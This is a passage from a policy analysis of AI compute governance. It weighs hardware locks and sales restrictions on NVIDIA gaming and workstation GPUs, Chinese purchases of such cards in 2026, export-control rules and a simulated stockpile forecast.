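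Petrie and Aarne estimate that a hardware change to data-centre GPUs would take 1 to 4 years to reach all leading designs. The new chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the old ones irrelevant to the largest training runs. This second period is short because AI companies add computing power so quickly.

Gamers replace their cards more slowly. If they replaced a fifth of the unlocked cards each year, a third would still be in use after five years, and many of the others would be for sale second-hand. Developers would probably buy them, as some buyers did with cards that lacked the mining limiter. A firmware licence could in theory reach existing cards sooner, but their owners have no reason to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of future purchases, but this would have little influence on the owner of an old or smuggled card.

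### Copy protection and the Clipper chip

Rohlf (2024) compares these locks to the copy protection on films and games, which is also meant to control a device in its owner's hands and has a poor record. He accepts that the iPhone's security processor has held up well in recent years, but expects attackers to invest far more in getting round export controls than in unlocking phones. He thinks a lock must be nearly perfect to have lasting value, and that attackers will try to steal the source code as well as study the chips.

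The comparison with pirated films is strongest for firmware, because anyone can copy a working bypass. Rohlf acknowledges that a separate secret in each chip could make the cost of an attack grow with the number of chips. His objection is therefore much weaker against fuses or a well-designed set of security blocks than against firmware licences.

Other critics point to the Clipper chip. The US government proposed it in 1993 for encrypting phone calls, and would have kept a copy of every key. Companies and civil-liberties groups objected, a researcher found a way round the key system in 1994, and the government gave up within a few years. Supporters of licences for AI chips reply that only data centres would need one, so ordinary consumers would be unaffected. That reply doesn't work for a lock on gaming cards, because nearly all their owners are ordinary consumers.

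Critics also worry about networks that operators keep offline for security, such as those holding medical or military data. Proponents have a good answer to this, since a licence is just a signed file that an operator can carry into the building on a storage device. Petrie would let operators of isolated chips apply by email, and Petrie and colleagues suggest one-way links that let licences in but no data out. An organisation with technical staff can do this routinely, but a family with a gaming computer and no internet connection would find it much harder.

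The proponents' most general reply is that a lock doesn't have to stop everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents firmware locks as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, alongside export controls, and does not expect them to be perfectly secure. For gaming cards, the workshops that double an RTX 4090's memory give an idea of how expensive a bypass would have to be to deter attackers. They already spend about $430 on parts for each card, plus labour, so a bypass in that price range would not deter them. Thousands of edits to the die probably would. However, as Rohlf points out, a lock offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has one, because developers will choose whichever chips are easiest to get, which could include older gaming cards without locks.

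## Purchase data and forecasts: how much consumer cards matter for large-model training

Any limit or lock on gaming cards would have some downside for their owners, so the case for one depends partly on how much large-model training would otherwise take place on these cards. Nobody publishes a figure for this. The best evidence comes from China, where export controls give AI companies a strong reason to use whatever NVIDIA chips they can get, and from a simulation of how many cards a determined buyer could collect.

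### A million cards in 2026

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million NVIDIA gaming and workstation cards since the start of the year. UDN's *FT：陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口* lists the main models as the RTX Pro 6000D, the RTX Pro 5000 and the RTX 5090. The RTX 5090 is a consumer GPU, and the other two are made for professional computers. There seems to be no public breakdown by model, so consumer cards could be a small part of the million or most of it.

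The companies bought these cards because Chinese chipmakers could not supply enough. Production of Chinese AI chips has more than doubled, but UDN puts the expected supply in 2026 at 3.5 million and demand at far more than 5 million. Many developers also prefer CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, to Huawei's equivalent, even though Huawei's Ascend 910C chip is faster than the NVIDIA cards at most tasks.

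According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*, the cards are useful for simpler AI work such as prefill, the phase in which a trained model processes a prompt. Prefill suits gaming cards because it relies mainly on arithmetic, as training does, but doesn't need the memory and fast links that large-model training requires.

Many Chinese companies rent data-centre GPUs abroad for more advanced work, which can include training. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* mentions a deal for Tencent to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia from Oracle. But renting is getting harder. NVIDIA has reportedly told its cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, and the BIS rule of 19 November restricts chips for data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of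 remote access. Developers who lose access to rented GPUs may start training on the cards they have in China.

Buyers in China will probably have better cards to choose from in 2027. NVIDIA's new RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card, has 84 gigabytes of memory and no NVLink. Its memory bandwidth is 1,398 gigabytes per second, just below the reported US threshold of 1,400. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that customers in China have ordered more than 6 million of these cards, mainly to run finished models. NVIDIA expects to make no more than 3 million in 2027. One source said NVIDIA's partners might receive only 5 to 10% of what they had requested, so buyers have a reason to order more than they need.

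Demand was much weaker a year earlier. In September 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms* reported weak interest in the RTX Pro 6000D despite bank forecasts of 1.5 to 2 million units. The same week, a Chinese regulator told companies to cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). By November 2026, NVIDIA had discontinued the card and its price in China had reportedly doubled.

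Gaming cards went through a similar slump. TechRadar's *Data centers in China are dumping rare 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* describes AI data centres that sold their cards because customers often used less than 20% of the centres' capacity, while the centres needed at least 70% to break even. The 2026 figure is therefore a poor guide to purchases in other years.

### Prices and checks in shops

The price of the RTX 5090 also suggests strong demand. NVIDIA's list price is $1,999, but in October 2026 Tom's Hardware found the card at only three resellers, for at least $7,199. A shortage of memory chips explains part of the increase. A clearer sign of AI demand came in May 2025, when *Nvidia's consumer graphics cards see price hikes in China* (Cao, 2025) reported that AI companies were stockpiling consumer cards after a US ban on the H20, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA had designed for China. The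 price of the RTX 5090 D rose by more than 10% in a month.

Tom's Hardware's *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* describes a customer in California who had to show identification and state where the RTX 5090 would be installed. Hardwareluxx notes that the law does not require the pledge form, and suggests that investigators could trace an exported card by its serial number. But the form does not record the serial number, so linking a card to the person who signed would be hard.

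### Whether the RTX 5090 may be sold to China

To sell the RTX 5090 to Chinese companies, an exporter needs either a licence or clearance under the notified exception, NAC, because the card's TPP of 6,704 is above the 4,800 threshold for consumer chips. News reports disagree about whether these sales are legal, and neither of the following descriptions matches the rules. Accounts of the Financial Times article describe all three models as compliant with US export controls, whereas CGTN (2025) called the RTX 5090 banned for use in China. CNAS (2024), a US think tank, is more accurate in saying that the rules require permission to export certain consumer GPUs.

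But the exception may not be available for this card. BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* (2024) excludes any shipment that also needs a licence under part 744 of the export regulations, which deals with particular users and uses. In April 2025, the US reportedly began to require a licence for chips above a certain memory bandwidth, and the RTX 5090 exceeds that threshold. If BIS imposed the requirement under part 744, every sale needs an individual licence. Sales of the RTX 5090 D ended that spring, which suggests that BIS did use part 744.

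A licence is possible in principle. In January, BIS (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and the RTX 5090 is far below both limits. However, Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that this applies only to exports from the United States, after independent testing there. BIS still normally refuses applications to ship such chips from other countries. Most gaming cards are assembled in Asia, so few would qualify unless they were first shipped to the United States.

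US law allows sellers to send an RTX 5090 to China only with permission from BIS. Some of the cards in the Financial Times figure may be smuggled, and others may be the cut-down RTX 5090 D V2, which a buyer could easily call an RTX 5090. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports* reports that AI companies had been buying the V2 because they could not get data-centre GPUs.

### A simulated stockpile

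In May 2024, IAPS tried to forecast such purchases. It simulated three scenarios in which a "stockpiler", representing Chinese buyers, tries to collect as many high-end consumer GPUs as possible by 2035.

| Scenario | How the stockpiler gets cards | How IAPS regards it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Imports legally, but not enough to provoke stricter controls | Likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly work and policy on consumer GPUs changes little |
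| Massive investment | Imports very large numbers legally, with broad access to the market | Implausible, because BIS would react; useful as an upper bound |
| Improved enforcement | Imports fewer cards legally and smuggles others | What could happen with better policy and enforcement |

IAPS concluded that a well-funded buyer could build a supercomputer from hundreds of thousands or millions of consumer GPUs within ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. IAPS forecast that data-centre GPUs would train large models three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. A million consumer cards would then match about 330,000 data-centre GPUs in 2025 and 200,000 in 2035.

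IAPS thought this would be enough to quickly replicate GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Within five years, the stockpiler could also train a model with as much computation as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. But it would not keep up with the leading developers, and its cards would probably provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips.

The GPT-4 claim can be checked roughly. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* places GPT-4 among models that took about 10²⁵ operations to train. About 6,000 RTX 5090s could do that many operations in 100 days at the speed of the cards in the larger group that Luo and colleagues tested. Finishing in the same time would take about 19,000 RTX 4090s at 60 trillion operations per second each, the speed at which they trained the much larger 72-billion-parameter model in the *SlideDP* tests.

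Either number is less than 2% of the cards that Chinese companies reportedly bought in 2026, so the companies certainly have enough computing power to train a model of this size. Whether they could connect the cards well enough is less certain, because the largest known training run that included consumer cards produced a model with only 8 billion parameters.

GPT-4 is also an old target. In January 2025, the US government's AI Diffusion Rule put the frontier at 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would need about 60,000 to 190,000 cards for 100 days, and the largest runs are probably bigger now.

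### How the forecast has held up

The purchases of a million cards in less than a year show that Chinese companies can buy NVIDIA cards in these numbers, but not that anyone could bring them together for one training run. The total looks closer to IAPS's massive-investment scenario, which IAPS considered implausible, than to its baseline, but the figures aren't directly comparable. IAPS imagined one stockpile of consumer cards in a single supercomputer, while the million cards include workstation cards, belong to many companies and mostly run trained models.

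The comparison with Chinese chips has proved more accurate. A million NVIDIA cards equals 29% of the expected domestic supply of 3.5 million chips. The percentage is probably lower when measured by computing power, since Huawei's best chip outperforms the cards at most tasks. It could be close to the one-fifth that IAPS forecast.

IAPS expected Chinese companies to lose interest in consumer cards if China could produce many more of its own chips and build good software for them. It also predicted those chips would be about as fast as high-end consumer GPUs. Production has since grown quickly, and Huawei's best chip performs better than predicted. But companies still buy NVIDIA cards because demand has grown even faster than production and many developers want to keep using CUDA.

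In 2024, a high-end consumer GPU cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startups turn to GeForce gaming GPUs* calculates that a Chinese company could buy 65 RTX 4090s for the price of one server with eight H20s. The gap is still large, even though the RTX 5090 has become much more expensive. At the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost over $900,000 in China, or about $112,500 per GPU. An RTX 5090 at the US reseller price of $7,199 costs about 6% of that.

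Decisions by the Chinese government could matter more than any change to gaming cards. About 600,000 H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing has not approved large imports. If the IAPS estimate of a threefold speed advantage applies to them, they would provide as much training capacity as about 1.8 million consumer cards. Releasing them would then add more capacity than all the gaming and workstation cards that Chinese companies are reported to have bought this year.

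### The case for exempting consumer cards

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how an international agreement could require locks of the flexHEG type on AI chips. They think it could probably leave out consumer GPUs, for several reasons:

- Inspectors and intelligence agencies would soon notice if a government or large company used consumer cards on a large scale.
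- There are probably too few consumer cards for anyone to build a large enough stockpile, and a buyer who took a bigger share of them would be more conspicuous.
- Nobody could realistically recall the cards that people already own, so new restrictions would do little to stop a malicious user who can get an old one.
- A small group with a few cards could run or adapt a model but not train a very powerful one.

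They conclude that the administrative burden, lost trade and reduced access to computing caused by restrictions would probably outweigh the security gains. This conclusion depends on governments making reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness for large-scale computing and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. Under this exemption, gamers would not need a guarantee processor or a licence, but their cards could still have a simple cap on links.

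The events of 2026 only partly support the first argument. Journalists found out about the purchases within months, but this did not stop the buyers, because they had no agreement to break. Aarne and Petrie also wrote in 2025 that major companies were not taking advantage of the low price of consumer GPUs. Since then, Chinese technology companies have bought these GPUs, and three of the largest have ordered over 3 million workstation cards with similar technology.

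The largest training runs are also easier to detect. At 600 watts per card, the 19,000 cards in the slower GPT-4 estimate would draw about 11 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres can supply. A run of 10²⁶ operations at the same speed would need about 115 megawatts and would be much harder to hide. Aarne and Petrie accept that some smaller projects will escape control, because they expect actors with far more computing power to develop more capable models and use them for defence.

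The argument about old cards is strong for the next few years but gets weaker for the largest models, since developers keep needing more computation. It does not weaken in the same way for a model as capable as GPT-4, because better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. The same stock of old cards therefore becomes more useful for training such a model over time.

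### Restricting sales of the most capable cards

IAPS would leave most consumer cards alone and restrict the ones best suited to AI. Under its proposal, BIS would deny the notified exception to any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads. BIS would also deny it to companies on US trade blacklists and those closely connected to them, and would require GPU makers to check their customers more carefully.

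Sales restrictions have practical advantages over a lock. Gamers in most countries would keep the full card, and attackers would have no firmware to break. BIS could also reverse a decision on a card or customer within weeks, without waiting for a new generation of chips. If the US government wants to limit inference as well as training, sales restrictions can do both.

The main weakness is smuggling, which becomes more profitable as the price difference between countries grows. BIS also needs enough staff to track the cards. IAPS urged Congress to approve BIS's request to raise its budget from $191 million to $223 million for fiscal 2025, and described the agency's tools as outdated.

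If BIS restricted the best gaming cards more tightly, Chinese AI companies could instead buy more workstation cards that stay below the thresholds, such as the RTX Pro 5500. A rule that covers only gaming cards would therefore inconvenience Chinese gamers without doing much to limit those companies.

### Making the cards more distinct

IAPS also wants GPU makers to look for technical ways to separate consumer and data-centre GPUs more clearly, so that BIS can aim its controls at the right chips. A limit in the hardware stays with the card when someone resells or smuggles it, and the seller doesn't need to find out what the buyer plans to do.

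Aarne and Petrie suggest a mild version, a small tax on consumer chips that can run any software or have fast networking. Most new cards might then resemble games consoles, which make it hard to run software the manufacturer has not approved. Buyers who need a general-purpose card could still pay the tax and get one.

How well a limit on links between computers would work depends on what people use the cards for. It would hardly affect a company that runs a whole model on one computer and only sends text to its customers. It can affect prefill, the step that processes the prompt, more because some companies run prefill on one chip and generate the answer on another, so the first chip has to send a record of the prompt to the second.

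This record takes up about 0.33 megabytes per token for a typical model with 70 billion parameters, or 3.3 gigabytes for a prompt of 10,000 tokens. At the speed Luo and colleagues measured, processing that prompt takes about seven seconds of one card's time. Sending the record would add about three seconds if outgoing data were capped at 1 gigabyte per second, and five and a half minutes if the cap were 10 megabytes per second. The lower cap would slow ordinary training nearly 50-fold. Some newer models need to send several times less data, and a company could avoid the transfer by running both phases on the same cards.

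Such a cap might therefore not only hinder training but also reduce demand from AI companies, which could make cards cheaper for gamers. But for someone who only wants to prevent the training of dangerous models, the effect on inference is unwanted.

### What NVIDIA would gain or lose

NVIDIA has a strong financial motive to steer AI companies away from gaming cards. The RTX PRO 6000, which uses the same die as the RTX 5090, costs about $16,000, according to GamesRadar+. That is about $167 per gigabyte of memory, compared with about $62 for the RTX 5090 at its list price. When memory is scarce, NVIDIA can earn much more by putting it on professional cards.

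This may already be affecting gamers. Tom's Hardware mentions a report that NVIDIA has stopped producing the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090 and plans to replace it at the top of the range with a 24-gigabyte RTX 5080.

IAPS warned in 2024 that makers might instead want consumer GPUs to be good at AI if these became their only way to earn money from the Chinese AI market. Something similar has happened with workstation cards. If NVIDIA sells 3 million RTX Pro 5500s at the reported price of $11,400, its revenue from them will be about $34 billion. GamesRadar+ does not expect NVIDIA to introduce an AI version of the mining limiter, because AI is now its main business and gaming is closer to a side project.

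A regulator could use NVIDIA's interest in the Chinese market. NVIDIA has complained that "outdated" export controls still cover gaming products released almost five years ago, and it has repeatedly designed slower cards to keep selling in China. If BIS exempted gaming cards that have a secure cap on outgoing data, as it suggested in 2023 for limited chips, NVIDIA would have a commercial reason to develop such a cap. The exemption would be worth less to NVIDIA if China blocked the cards itself, as it reportedly did with the RTX 5090 D V2 in May 2026.
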